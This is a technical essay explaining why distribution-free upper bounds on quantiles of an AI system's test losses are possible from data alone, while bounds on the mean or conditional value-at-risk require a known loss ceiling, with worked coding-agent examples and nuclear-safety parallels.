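# Why certifying conditional value-at-risk needs bounded losses while quantile bounds do not

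## Quantiles, tail averages and what a certificate promises

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose a developer runs an AI system 1,000 times and scores the harm done in each run. The developer can use the scores to compute an upper bound on the 95th percentile of the loss that holds with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of losses. But the developer can't use the scores alone to compute a finite upper bound on the average of the worst 5% of cases with the same guarantee. That requires knowing something before the test about how large losses can be, most simply a ceiling that no loss can exceed.

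Both measures come from finance. The percentile is called value-at-risk (VaR) there, and banking rules such as Basel I and Basel II use a version of it, according to the tutorial *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008). The tail average is called conditional value-at-risk or expected shortfall. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) proved that these are the same quantity.

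Engineers now also apply the tail average to AI output. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 write rules for admitting requests to a GPU, and compared each rule with first-come, first-served on the same streams of requests. Rules written for the best average result cut the mean cost by 29.8%, but they did worse than the baseline on 7.5% of streams and raised the cost by 9.2% on average over the worst 5% of comparisons. Targeting the 95th percentile of the cost difference and targeting CVaR both cut the mean cost by 12.3%, but over the worst 5% CVaR gave a reduction of 6.0%, compared with 4.1% for the percentile. (Cost changes are percentages of the baseline's average cost.) The percentile objective controlled where the worst 5% began but not how bad the results were beyond that point.

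### Loss, quantile and mean

The loss, X, is a number that measures how bad one run or output of the system was, with larger values being worse. It could be dollars, hours of repair work or a severity grade. It varies from run to run because the inputs vary, and often because the system itself behaves randomly. Its cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), is the probability that the loss is at most x.

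The quantile at level β, or VaR at level β, is the smallest value x for which F(x) is at least β. At β = 0.95 this is the 95th percentile, so at least 95% of runs have a loss no larger than it. Taking the smallest such x gives a single value even when F jumps past 0.95 or stays flat at exactly 0.95. The quantile is finite for any β below 1, but the mean, E[X], can be infinite if extreme losses are likely enough.

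*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) expresses the mean, VaR and CVaR as weighted averages of quantiles. Let Q(p) be the quantile at level p, with p running from 0 to 1. The mean weights every level equally, VaR puts all the weight on the single level β, and CVaR puts equal weight on the levels from β upward and none on those below.

### Two formulas for CVaR

That last case is the first formula:

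CVaR at level β = 1/(1−β) × ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from β to 1.

At β = 0.95, the factor in front of the integral is 20. The integral runs up to 1, so it includes quantiles at levels such as 0.999 and 0.99999, and 1,000 runs give very little information about those. Because CVaR averages the quantiles from level β up to 1, it is never below the quantile at β or the mean.

The second formula looks quite different. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that

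CVaR at level β = the minimum over t of { t + E[(X−t)+] / (1−β) },

where (X−t)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not. To see why, start with a low t and raise it slowly. The first term grows at rate 1. The second shrinks at rate P(X > t)/(1−β), because each run still above t now exceeds it by a little less. As long as more than a share 1−β of runs lies above t, the second effect is the stronger and the total falls. It stops falling when t reaches the quantile. There the expression equals the quantile plus the average excess over it, with that excess spread over the worst 1−β of cases, which is the tail average again.

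Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted the formula for optimization. The expression is convex in t, so a computer can minimize it without first finding the quantile. The formula is useful for certification because the expression is at least as large as CVaR for any fixed t. An upper bound on the mean of (X−t)+ therefore gives an upper bound on CVaR, so the difficulty of bounding CVaR reduces to the difficulty of bounding a mean.

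Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 proof assumed that the loss has a continuous CDF. Their 2002 paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers general distributions, including discrete ones. The discrete case matters here because AI test scores often take only a few values.

### One worst value, moved from 10 to 10,000

Suppose a coding agent's loss is the number of hours an engineer needs to repair whatever the agent broke. If 90% of runs need no repair, 9% need 1 hour and 1% need 10 hours, then F is 0.90 at zero and 0.99 at 1, so the 95th percentile is 1 hour. The mean is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.19 hours.

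CVaR at level 0.95 is the average over the worst 5% of cases. The 10-hour runs make up 1% of all cases. The other 4% come from the 1-hour runs, which make up 9%, so only part of that group counts. The average is (0.01 × 10 + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 2.8 hours. The second formula gives the same result. Its expression is smallest at t = 1, where it equals 1 + (0.01 × 9)/0.05 = 2.8, compared with 3.8 at t = 0 and 10 at t = 10.

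The partial counting is easy to get wrong. Neither the average of all losses at or above the quantile (1.9 hours) nor the average of those strictly above it (10 hours) is CVaR. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that CVaR may require averaging a fractional number of scenarios. Acerbi and Tasche avoid the word "conditional" in their definition because, for discrete losses, the quantity is generally not a conditional average.

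Now let the worst outcome cost 10,000 hours in place of 10, and leave every probability as it was.

| Measure | Worst value 10 | Worst value 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 100.09 |
| CVaR at level 0.95 | 2.8 | 2,000.8 |

The percentile stays at 1 hour, and would stay there even if the worst value were a billion. The mean rises by about 100 hours. CVaR rises by 20 times as much, because each case in the worst 5% has 1/(1−β) = 20 times the weight in CVaR that it has in the mean.

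Whether the quantile's insensitivity to the size of the worst losses is a fault depends on the purpose. Sarykalin and colleagues count it as an advantage when data on extreme losses are poor, because estimates of VaR are then more stable. But VaR may completely miss the enormous loss that a "naked" option, their example, has a very small chance of producing. A harmful AI system can have the same risk profile. The insensitivity also makes the quantile much easier to certify, because one can bound it without knowing how large the worst losses are.

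Another reason to want CVaR is that it is subadditive, meaning that the CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs. Karimi and colleagues use this property to compare a new rule with an old one without computing the best achievable cost, which usually takes too much computation. The new rule's excess over that optimum equals the old rule's excess plus the new rule's cost minus the old rule's. If the CVaR of this cost difference is negative, subadditivity guarantees that the new rule has the smaller tail average of excess cost. The same argument would not work for percentiles, because VaR is not subadditive.

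Anyone who takes a CVaR formula from the literature should check its conventions first. Acerbi and Tasche treat low values as losses, write α for the small share of bad cases, and integrate from 0 to α. Sarykalin and colleagues treat high values as losses and write α for the high confidence level, but they also print the integral from 0 to α. Taken literally, their formula with α = 0.95 averages the best 95% of cases, and in the example above it would give about 0.05 hours instead of the correct 2.8. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) contained a similar error, which Thomas (2020) corrected in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*.

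### From an estimate to a certificate

So far we have assumed that F is known, but a tester has only a sample. The obvious estimate of CVaR from 1,000 runs is the average of the 50 largest losses. Acerbi and Tasche proved that such averages converge to the true value as the sample grows, provided the true value is finite. Convergence alone does not bound the error at 1,000 runs. An estimate can also understate the risk. For a continuous loss, the 950th smallest of 1,000 observations lies below the true 95th percentile about half the time.

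A certificate is an upper bound U, computed from n test losses, that is at least the true risk with probability at least 1−δ. The risk can be a quantile, a mean or a CVaR. The definition involves two probabilities, and they concern different things:

- β concerns cases. It picks out the part of the loss distribution in question, such as the worst 5% of runs.
- δ concerns the luck of the sample. It is the largest tolerable chance that the 1,000 runs happened to be so mild that U came out below the truth.

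The running example uses n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.95. A certificate for the quantile then means that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of runs have a loss of at most U. The first 95% is 1 − δ and the second is β, and they are equal only by coincidence. Karimi and colleagues keep β at 0.95 but ask for 99% confidence, so their δ is 0.01. Lowering δ doesn't change which quantile is being bounded, but it makes the bound more cautious and therefore larger. *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (2026) describes this trade-off for a quantile bound in a control problem, but uses β for the failure probability.

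The 95% confidence is a property of the procedure. If many teams each ran 1,000 fresh tests and applied the same rule, at most about one in twenty would get a bound that is too low. A single team that gets U = 12 cannot tell from its data whether its bound is true. The rule also has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a deployment framework that qualifies AI agents for use in companies by an upper confidence bound on CVaR. It requires the loss function, tail level, risk tolerance and confidence level to be fixed before anyone examines the held-out results. A tester who tries several tail levels and reports the most flattering one loses the guarantee that the bound fails with probability at most δ.

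A "distribution-free" certificate must also hold for every loss distribution in a stated broad class, with the same δ for all of them and without a fitted model. The broader the class, the stronger the claim. The class can include every distribution on the real line for quantiles, but not for the mean, since only trivial tests of an unbounded mean exist, as Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026) proved in *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints*. CVaR has the same problem, but a known ceiling on losses narrows the class enough to make finite bounds possible. *Fast Risk Certification* applies the term "distribution-free" only to its VaR bound, because the fast approximate model behind that bound is built around a particular distribution of the uncertain parameters.

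### Independent runs from the conditions of use

Distribution-free guarantees still rest on assumptions. Every certificate considered from here on assumes that the n test runs are independent and come from the same conditions as the runs in actual use. Repeating ten prompts a hundred times each gives 1,000 runs, but not 1,000 independent samples of what users will ask. If the prompts come from a red team, the certificate covers the loss under red-team prompts. If the system changes after the test, or a new kind of user starts using it, the loss distribution changes and the certificate no longer applies.

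In practice, this assumption may well fail more often than any part of the mathematics. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies a setting where testers see outcomes only for selected cases. Its certificates need extra error bounds for the unseen cases and a separate allowance for the chance that those bounds fail. The certificates also widen as the observed cases become less representative. *READY or Not* raises a related point about agents whose actions affect what happens next. Their losses have to come from runs or simulations of the policy that will be deployed, since replaying saved records is not enough.

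Choosing among systems can also bias the results from a sample. A developer who tests twenty versions on the same 1,000 inputs and keeps the best has selected partly for luck on those inputs. Karimi and colleagues avoid this by certifying only the final rule, on workloads not used in the search. Snell and colleagues allow data to be reused, but with m candidates, each bound must have a failure probability of at most δ/m, which is 0.0025 for twenty versions and δ = 0.05.

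## How ranked test losses bound a quantile without a ceiling

A tester bounds a quantile by sorting the n test losses from smallest to largest and reporting the k-th, called the order statistic X_(k). With 1,000 runs, β = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the tester reports the 962nd smallest loss, twelve places above the 950th, which would be a plain estimate of the quantile. Calculating k = 962 requires no information about the loss distribution.

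### Counting the losses below the quantile

Let q be the true quantile at level β, and assume for now that the loss is continuously distributed, so each run has probability exactly β of a loss below q. The bound X_(k) is the k-th smallest of the n losses. It fails when it is below q, which happens exactly when at least k of the losses are below q.

The runs are independent, so the number of losses below q behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability β. In other words, it has a binomial(n, β) distribution, and

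P(X_(k) < q) = P(a binomial(n, β) count is at least k).

The right-hand side depends only on n, β and k, so the tester picks the smallest k for which a binomial(n, β) count is at most k−1 with probability at least 1−δ. The bound then fails with probability at most δ. A larger k would also be valid but would give a looser bound.

In the running example, the count has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of about 6.9. It is at most 960 with probability 94.0%, just below the required 95%, and at most 961 with probability 95.7%, so k−1 is 961 and k is 962. The tester reports U = X_(962), which is also the 39th largest loss. If that loss is 12 hours of repair work, the tester can certify with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs need at most 12 hours of repair. The true confidence is 95.7% because k has to be a whole number.

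A team must also fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose it plans 59 runs and will certify a limit of 12 hours if none exceeds it. One run exceeds it, so the team adds 34 more and certifies the limit if none of those does. Either 59 runs with no exceedance or 93 with at most one would be a valid plan if the team had chosen it at the start. But if 5% of all runs exceed 12 hours, the team's two chances together give it a 7.5% probability of passing, above the promised maximum of 5%.

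Snell and colleagues describe this use of a single order statistic as the standard distribution-free method for quantiles, and compared it with others on an image-recognition task. At one VaR level, its upper bound on the loss averaged 0.166, against an observed loss of 0.132. Two methods that bound all quantiles at once gave looser bounds of 0.179 and 0.287 at the same level.

### A billion hours counts as one loss above the bound

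In the running example, the 38 losses ranked above X_(962) affect the calculation only by being above it. If the largest of them changes from 13 hours to a billion, the 962nd smallest loss and the certificate stay the same. The proof uses only whether each loss is below q, not how far it is from q.

The quantile has the same property, which is why the method works for it. Suppose the tester scores each run by the logarithm of repair hours plus one, instead of the hours. The ranking of the runs doesn't change, and the new 95th percentile is the old one converted to the new scale. The mean doesn't carry over this way, because the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. Fraser (1954), in *Non-Parametric Theory*, required a "location parameter" to follow any order-preserving change of scale when nothing is known about the shape of the distribution, and showed that only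 percentiles do.

### Ties are harmless

The method does not need a continuous loss, although textbook statements of it often assume one. Mendizábal and Pelayo (2008), in *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the “Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty” Methodologies*, for example, adopt a continuous probability density before introducing order statistics. Requiring continuity would seriously restrict the method's use on AI tests, where scores are frequently whole numbers or grades and many runs tie on the same value. Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, first weakened the assumption from a continuous density to a continuous CDF and then modified the method to cover any CDF.

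The quantile q is the smallest value at which F reaches β, so F is below β everywhere to the left of q. The probability of a loss strictly below q is therefore at most β. The coin in the proof now lands heads with probability at most β, so k or more heads are no more likely than before, and the upper bound still fails with probability at most δ.

The chance of failure can be much lower, as the coding agent from the previous section shows. 90% of its runs need no repair, and the 95th percentile is 1 hour. The bound X_(962) would fail only if at least 962 of the 1,000 runs needed no repair. The expected number is 900, and the chance of 962 or more is less than one in a billion. A typical sample has about 900 losses of zero, 90 of 1 hour and 10 of 10 hours, so the 962nd smallest loss is 1 hour, which equals the true percentile.

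The certificate's wording matters when there are ties. Under the certificate, at least 95% of runs have a loss of *at most* U. Changing "at most" to "less than" would make this false in the example, because only 90% of runs have a loss below 1 hour.

### Wilks's formula and the smallest useful test

The method also shows how few runs a tester can get away with. The highest rank available is k = n, the largest loss in the sample. It falls below q only if all n losses do, which has probability β to the power n. The largest loss is therefore a valid bound when

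βⁿ ≤ δ.

At δ = 0.05, this takes 59 runs for the 95th percentile, 299 for the 99th and 2,995 for the 99.9th. The number of runs is close to 3/(1−β), so each additional nine in β multiplies it by about ten.

Engineers know this as Wilks's formula. Lemaitre and Iooss cite Samuel Wilks's 1941 paper, *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits*, in *WilksFormula*, their documentation for an R function. An upper tolerance limit is a value that covers at least a share β of the population with confidence 1−δ. This is the same as a certificate for the β-quantile, because at least a share β of cases lies at or below U exactly when U is at least q. Confidence ranges of this general kind go back at least to Thompson (1936), in *On Confidence Ranges for the Median and Other Expectation Distributions*.

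The formula is best known for its use in nuclear safety. To license a reactor, analysts simulate accidents such as a loss of coolant. Until the late 1980s they fed deliberately pessimistic values into pessimistic models. In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its rules to accept realistic models as well, if the analyst accounted for the uncertainty in the result. Mendizábal and Pelayo, who worked for Spain's nuclear regulator, describe the most widely used methods for doing so. The analyst draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs the simulation n times, sorts the outputs and compares a high order statistic with the safety limit.

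*A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives one such criterion for a loss of coolant, which is that the metal cladding of the fuel rods must stay at or below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95%. Finland's guide calls for 95% probability with 95% confidence. The *Technical report on regulatory requirements and practices for uncertainty evaluations* from MDEP, a group of national nuclear regulators, recommends enough runs to support the same figures. A minimum of 59 runs is attractive when the simulation is slow and takes a lot of computing.

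A quantile suits the cladding problem better than it suits many AI harms. Mendizábal and Pelayo treat the safety limit as a cautiously low estimate of the point where damage begins, so the regulator mainly wants to know how often the temperature exceeds it. A developer whose agent can delete one file or an entire database also needs to know how far past the limit a bad run goes. The reactor analyst can also draw inputs independently from distributions specified in advance, while an AI tester has to find inputs that represent real use.

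### The price of using few runs

The largest of 59 losses is a valid bound on the 95th percentile, but usually a loose one. Hallee (2019), in *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*, used simulation to measure how loose it is. He drew samples from a standard normal distribution, whose 95th and 99th percentiles are 1.645 and 2.326, and repeated each test 10,000 times. He also tested the second to fifth largest losses as bounds, which need more runs for the same guarantee.

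| Loss reported | Runs for the 95th percentile | Average bound (true value 1.645) | Runs for the 99th percentile | Average bound (true value 2.326) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 59 | 2.313 | 299 | 2.874 |
| Second largest | 93 | 2.115 | 473 | 2.716 |
| Third largest | 124 | 2.034 | 628 | 2.643 |
| Fourth largest | 153 | 1.989 | 773 | 2.605 |
| Fifth largest | 181 | 1.954 | 913 | 2.576 |

With 59 runs, the average bound was about 41% too high and close to the true 99th percentile. Hallee recommended using the fourth largest value from 153 runs for the reactor he was studying, which cut the overshoot to 21% and made the results more repeatable. The largest value in a sample also lacks the protection described above, so if one of 59 losses is a billion hours, the bound is a billion hours.

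For a continuous loss, we can calculate the average overshoot in rank without simulation. The share of the population at or below X_(k) follows a beta distribution with mean k/(n+1), whatever F is. That mean is 98.3% for the largest of 59 losses and 96.1% for the 962nd of 1,000, so the bound in the running example is on average only about one percentage point above its target in rank. On Hallee's normal distribution, that would mean a bound of about 1.76, which is 7% too high. The same gap in rank can mean many more hours when large losses are common.

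### Why other formulas don't do better

Fraser's paper largely rules out more efficient bounds, such as ones that interpolate between neighbouring losses or use the spacing of the largest ones. He proved that if an upper confidence bound for a percentile has exactly the stated confidence for every distribution with a density, it must equal one of the order statistics or plus or minus infinity, although a random draw may decide which. Herbert Robbins had reached a similar conclusion for tolerance limits in 1944, but only for bounds that vary continuously with the data.

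Fraser also identified the best valid bound, in the sense that no other has a better chance of falling below any given value above the true percentile. It picks at random between two neighbouring order statistics, with odds that make the confidence exact. In the running example, the tester would get exactly 95% confidence by reporting X_(962) with probability of about 0.6 and X_(961) otherwise. Always reporting X_(962) gives a bound at most one place higher in the ranking, and few people would want a safety certificate that depends on a random draw.

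The theorem covers only one-sided bounds, and Fraser gives examples of two-sided intervals whose endpoints are not order statistics. It also leaves out bounds with more confidence than they need, such as X_(962) plus one hour, but these offer no obvious advantage. Other methods can need many more runs. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, L.A. and colleagues, 2018) gives an interval for VaR that also needs no restriction on the tail. At β = 0.95 and 95% confidence, the interval needs nearly 3,000 runs before its upper end is finite, while the largest loss gives an upper bound after 59.

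### What lies above the bound

A certificate of 12 hours at the 95th percentile allows up to 5% of runs to exceed 12 hours, by any amount. A service that handles 10,000 tasks a day could have 500 such runs daily without contradicting it. The tester should publish the 38 losses above X_(962), but they don't limit how large a future loss can be. The tester also can't tell from the original 1,000 losses whether a later change in users or conditions has made the certificate out of date.

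A higher percentile is closer to the worst cases, but the number of runs limits how high a percentile the ranked losses can bound. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the condition βⁿ ≤ δ holds only up to β = 0.9970. All 1,000 losses fall below the 99.9th percentile with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even the largest loss is therefore too low far more often than the allowed 5%, and there is no higher rank to use. Mendizábal and Pelayo define the order statistic after the last, number n+1, as the maximum of the output's possible range, which is B if the tester knows a ceiling B and infinity if there is no ceiling.

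Without a ceiling on losses, no calculation can turn every set of 1,000 losses into a finite upper bound on the 99.9th percentile that holds with 95% confidence. Suppose a rule claimed to do so, and consider the bounds it tends to produce for a harmless system. A second system could behave identically except that slightly more than one run in 1,000 loses M hours, where M is far larger than any of those bounds. The second system's 99.9th percentile is M, but a test of 1,000 runs has an almost 37% chance of containing no M-hour losses. The data then look just like data from the harmless system, and the rule returns a bound far below M. The rule therefore fails about 37% of the time, when it may fail only 5% of the time.

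By the same reasoning, a valid rule can return a finite number with probability at most δ/βⁿ, whatever the system, which is about 14% here. A tester can reach this limit by reporting the largest loss in a random 14% of tests and infinity in the rest, which is valid but of no practical use. A rule that always reports the loss at a fixed rank must report infinity here to be valid.

The unreachable levels don't affect a bound on the 95th percentile, but they do affect one on CVaR, which averages the quantiles at every level from β up to 1. With 1,000 runs, the levels above 0.9970 make up about 6% of the weight in CVaR at level 0.95, and the only dependable upper bound on the quantiles there is infinity. This range is roughly 3/n wide after n runs, so more testing narrows it but never closes it. The true quantiles in the range may be modest, but including an infinite bound over any positive width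 makes the bound on CVaR infinite.

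## Why data alone cannot bound a mean or CVaR from above

Ranked losses give no finite upper bound on CVaR, because they cannot bound the highest quantiles. No other method based on data alone gives one either, even if it uses the sizes of the losses or many more runs. A system with two possible losses is enough to prove this.

Suppose a run loses M hours with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the mean loss is pM. All n test runs show zero loss with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Let U₀ be the upper bound on the mean that the tester's rule gives in that case. If U₀ is below pM, the rule fails whenever all n losses are zero. A certificate may fail with probability at most δ, so U₀ must be at least pM as long as (1−p)ⁿ exceeds δ.

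M can be arbitrarily large in this argument. The chance of a clean record depends only on p, so U₀ would have to be at least pM for every M, which is impossible for a finite number. If p is at most 1−β, the worst 1−β of cases include all the M-hour runs, and the rest are zeros. CVaR is therefore pM/(1−β), the mean divided by 1−β, so it has no finite upper bound either.

With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the argument works for any p up to just under 0.3%. Here is the case p = 0.1%:

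| M (hours) | Chance of 1,000 clean runs | 95th percentile | Mean | CVaR at level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.8% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| 10 million | 36.8% | 0 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

A tester who sees 1,000 zeros cannot tell which row applies. The ranked-loss bound on the 95th percentile is zero, which is correct in every row. A million runs would almost certainly reveal a one-in-a-thousand loss, but they would miss a one-in-a-million loss 37% of the time. If M were a thousand times larger, that rarer loss would produce the same means as in the table.

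### Records that are not clean

The same reasoning applies to any record of losses, any system and any valid rule. As in the earlier argument about the 99.9th percentile, we give each run an added probability p of losing M hours. That argument required p above 0.1%, so a long enough test would have exposed the rare loss. For the mean, p can be as small as we like, because a large enough M still pushes the mean above any number K.

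Suppose the rule gives a bound below K for the original system with probability r. The altered system produces no M-hour loss in n runs with probability (1−p)ⁿ, and in that case the rule still gives a bound below K with probability r. The overall probability of a bound below K for the altered system is therefore at least r(1−p)ⁿ. Every such bound is a failure, so r(1−p)ⁿ is at most δ. Letting p shrink to zero shows that r is at most δ.

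This holds for every K, so a valid rule returns a finite upper bound on the mean with probability at most δ, however safe the system is and however many runs the tester makes. At δ = 0.05, a tester could do equally well by skipping the test and reporting a bound of zero hours with probability 5% and infinity otherwise. CVaR is never below the mean, so the same limit applies to upper bounds on CVaR.

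### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Statisticians have known this since Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a more general result. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out its three conditions on the class of distributions that the tester considers possible:

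- Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
- Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class.
- Mixing two distributions in the class, in any proportion, gives another distribution in the class.

The theorem applies to any bounded statistic, such as one that equals 1 if a test rejects and 0 if it does not. Over all distributions in the class with mean m, the statistic's expected value has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, and neither bound depends on m. Even a tester who knows that the mean is either 1 hour or a million hours can't reliably tell from the data which it is.

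The proof in *uniformity topics*, a set of lecture notes on a University of Chicago site, starts from a distribution P with mean m under which the statistic's expected value is close to its least upper bound over all distributions with that mean. For any other mean m′, giving weight 1/j to a distribution with mean m + j(m′−m) and the remaining weight to P produces a mixture with mean exactly m′. All n runs come from P with probability (1−1/j)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as j grows, so the statistic's expected value barely changes. The least upper bound at m′ is therefore at least as large as the one at m. Exchanging m and m′ gives equality, and applying the same argument to 1 minus the statistic proves the result for the greatest lower bound.

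A test of "the mean is zero" with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% throughout the class therefore detects any other mean with probability at most 5%. Similarly, a confidence interval that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the class must also contain any other number at least 95% of the time. For the coding agent whose mean is 0.19 hours, the interval would have to contain a billion hours that often. If an interval is certain to have a finite upper end for even one distribution in the class, its guaranteed coverage over the whole class is zero.

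Repair hours are never negative, so the class of nonnegative losses violates the second condition, and the theorem doesn't apply as stated. But the half of its proof that raises the mean from m to a larger m′ still works, because it only requires mixing in a distribution with a very large mean, and the class contains plenty of those. This half applies to the event that the reported bound is below K. For systems with means above K, the event is always a failure, so its probability is at most δ. Its probability for a system with a small mean can be no greater than the least upper bound of its probabilities among those systems, so it is also at most δ, and data alone still cannot bound the mean from above.

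Lower bounds on the mean of a nonnegative loss do exist, because lowering the mean would require mixing in a distribution with a hugely negative mean, which nonnegative losses rule out. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, describe the general pattern that a known endpoint on one side of the loss range makes bounds on that side possible.

### Remedies that do not help

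Assuming that the loss has a finite variance does not make an upper bound possible from data alone, because the two-point loss already has finite moments of every order. According to *uniformity topics*, the distributions with a finite second moment satisfy the theorem's conditions, and so do those with infinitely many finite moments. A moment assumption helps only if it gives a numerical bound on the moment.

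Assuming that the loss has some unknown ceiling does not help either. The two-point loss is itself bounded by M, and the class of all bounded losses meets every condition of the theorem, since a mixture of two bounded losses is bounded. Most systems do have some limit to the damage, but knowing this adds nothing to the certificate until someone specifies the limit.

Randomizing the bound cannot help either, because the theorem covers randomized procedures. It also covers sequential procedures, in which the tester decides after each run whether to continue, provided that testing is certain to stop eventually. If the test of a safe system stops after finitely many runs, a rare loss with small enough probability p would almost certainly not have occurred in those runs.

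*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2026) gives a lower bound on the average length of tests that are certain to reject a false hypothesis eventually. Such a test needs at least log(1/δ)/D runs on average, where δ is the allowed probability of rejecting a true hypothesis. D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly data tell two distributions apart, between the true distribution and any distribution that satisfies the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that the mean loss is at least c, and the system is in fact safe. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous loss makes the hypothesis true, and the divergence is only about one in a million. With δ = 0.05, the test therefore needs at least about 3 million runs on average. But the added chance can be made as small as we like if the loss is made large enough, so D is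 zero and no finite number of runs is enough.

The usual textbook formula, the sample mean plus 1.645 standard errors, does not solve the problem. After 1,000 zeros, both the sample mean and the standard error are zero, so the formula gives a bound of zero. If p is one in 100,000, all 1,000 runs give zero 99% of the time, so the nominal 95% bound holds at most 1% of the time. *uniformity topics* gives the corresponding example for the t-test. For any number of runs and any probability below 1, there is a distribution with mean zero for which the test rejects a mean of zero with at least that probability.

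This is consistent with the central limit theorem. For each fixed system with a finite, nonzero variance, the formula's coverage approaches 95% as the number of runs grows. But the number of runs needed to get close to 95% depends on the system, and no number is large enough for all of them.

### A good estimate with an unknown error

Data alone can't guarantee an upper bound, but it can give good estimates, a contrast that Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) draw in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*. For every distribution with a finite variance σ², statisticians can estimate the mean without knowing σ, with an error that is at most a constant times σ√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1−δ. A tester can therefore be confident that the estimate is within a small multiple of σ of the true mean, but can't state that margin in hours because σ is unknown.

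The sample standard deviation cannot replace σ, because rare large losses can contribute most of the variance and still be missing from the sample. Hammouda and colleagues measure this difficulty by the share of the sample that is useful for estimating σ. If the tester supplies a lower limit on that share, valid intervals exist, and they widen as the limit falls. The limit has to come from outside the sample, because Hammouda and colleagues proved that no method can use the sample to narrow the interval when the share is above the limit and still keep the interval valid.

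They also argue that the difficult case is realistic. In their construction with 200 observations and δ = 0.05, the troublesome part of the population has a weight of about 1.5%, or three observations on average. Insurance portfolios with very rare catastrophic claims look like this. Deleting those observations as outliers would change the quantity the statistician wants to know.

### The ceiling has to come from outside the test

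Bahadur and Savage's argument also rules out estimating a loss ceiling from the runs and then using a method for bounded losses. Chen lists three quantities that no number computed from the data can exceed with any guaranteed positive probability: the variance, the difference between the mean and the median, and the top of the loss range.

All three fail because a valid upper bound on any of them would give a valid upper bound on the mean, which data alone cannot provide. For example, adding a bound on the difference between the mean and the median to a bound on the median would bound the mean, as would putting a bound on σ into the error formula above. The two-point loss is enough to show the failure for the top of the range, since 1,000 zeros are compatible with any M.

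With 95% confidence, at least 99.7% of runs have a loss no larger than the largest of 1,000 observed losses. The true ceiling may be higher, and the data don't limit how much higher. Doubling the largest observed loss to get a cautious ceiling is still an assumption about the system.

It is reasonable to believe that no coding agent will ever cause a trillion hours of repair work, and that belief is itself a ceiling on the loss. The theorem shows that the grounds for such a ceiling must come from outside the n observed losses, for instance from what the agent has access to or what it would cost to replace everything it can reach. It does not imply that enormous losses are likely.

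### Why the quantile escapes

A small shift of probability affects a quantile and the mean very differently. If a share p of the probability in a system's loss distribution moves to a very large value M, the chance that the change shows up in n runs is at most np. With 1,000 runs and p equal to one in a million, the probability of any particular test result therefore changes by at most 0.1 percentage points.

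The new quantile at level β is the old quantile at level β/(1−p) or M, whichever is smaller. For β = 0.95 and p at one in a million, the level rises from 0.95 to about 0.950001, while the mean rises by about pM, which is 1,000 hours if M is a billion hours. A test that can't detect the shift can still give a sound bound on the quantile because the level barely changes, but to bound the mean it would have to allow for an increase of any size.

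Even a quantile can jump after a tiny shift in probability. Exactly 99% of the coding agent's runs need at most 1 hour of repair, so its 99th percentile is 1 hour, and shifting any probability to larger losses raises it to 10 hours. But the quantile rises only to the next loss in the distribution, however large M is. The order-statistic bound also allows for this jump. At β = 0.99, the tester reports the 996th smallest of 1,000 losses, which is usually 10 hours for this agent.

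Medarametla and Candès (2021), in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, read Bahadur and Savage as a reason to study quantities that are robust to outliers in prediction problems, so they chose the median over the mean.

### Evidence as a bet

When losses can't be negative, a rare unseen loss can raise the mean or CVaR without limit but can't lower them much. If 100 of 1,000 runs each lose 10 hours, the mean loss is unlikely to be far below 1 hour, whatever the unseen losses are. Data alone can therefore show that the risk is high, but not that it is low.

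E-variables make this asymmetry exact. An e-variable for a hypothesis is a nonnegative statistic whose average is at most one whenever the hypothesis is true. It can be read as the payout from a $1 bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most $1, so the chance of receiving $20 or more is at most 1 in 20. A payout of $20 therefore justifies rejecting the hypothesis at δ = 0.05. Over independent runs, the bettor can reinvest each payout, so the payouts multiply. Ramdas and Wang (2025) show in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that a test with any real power exists exactly when an e-variable with real power does, so proving that no e-variable has power also proves that no test does.

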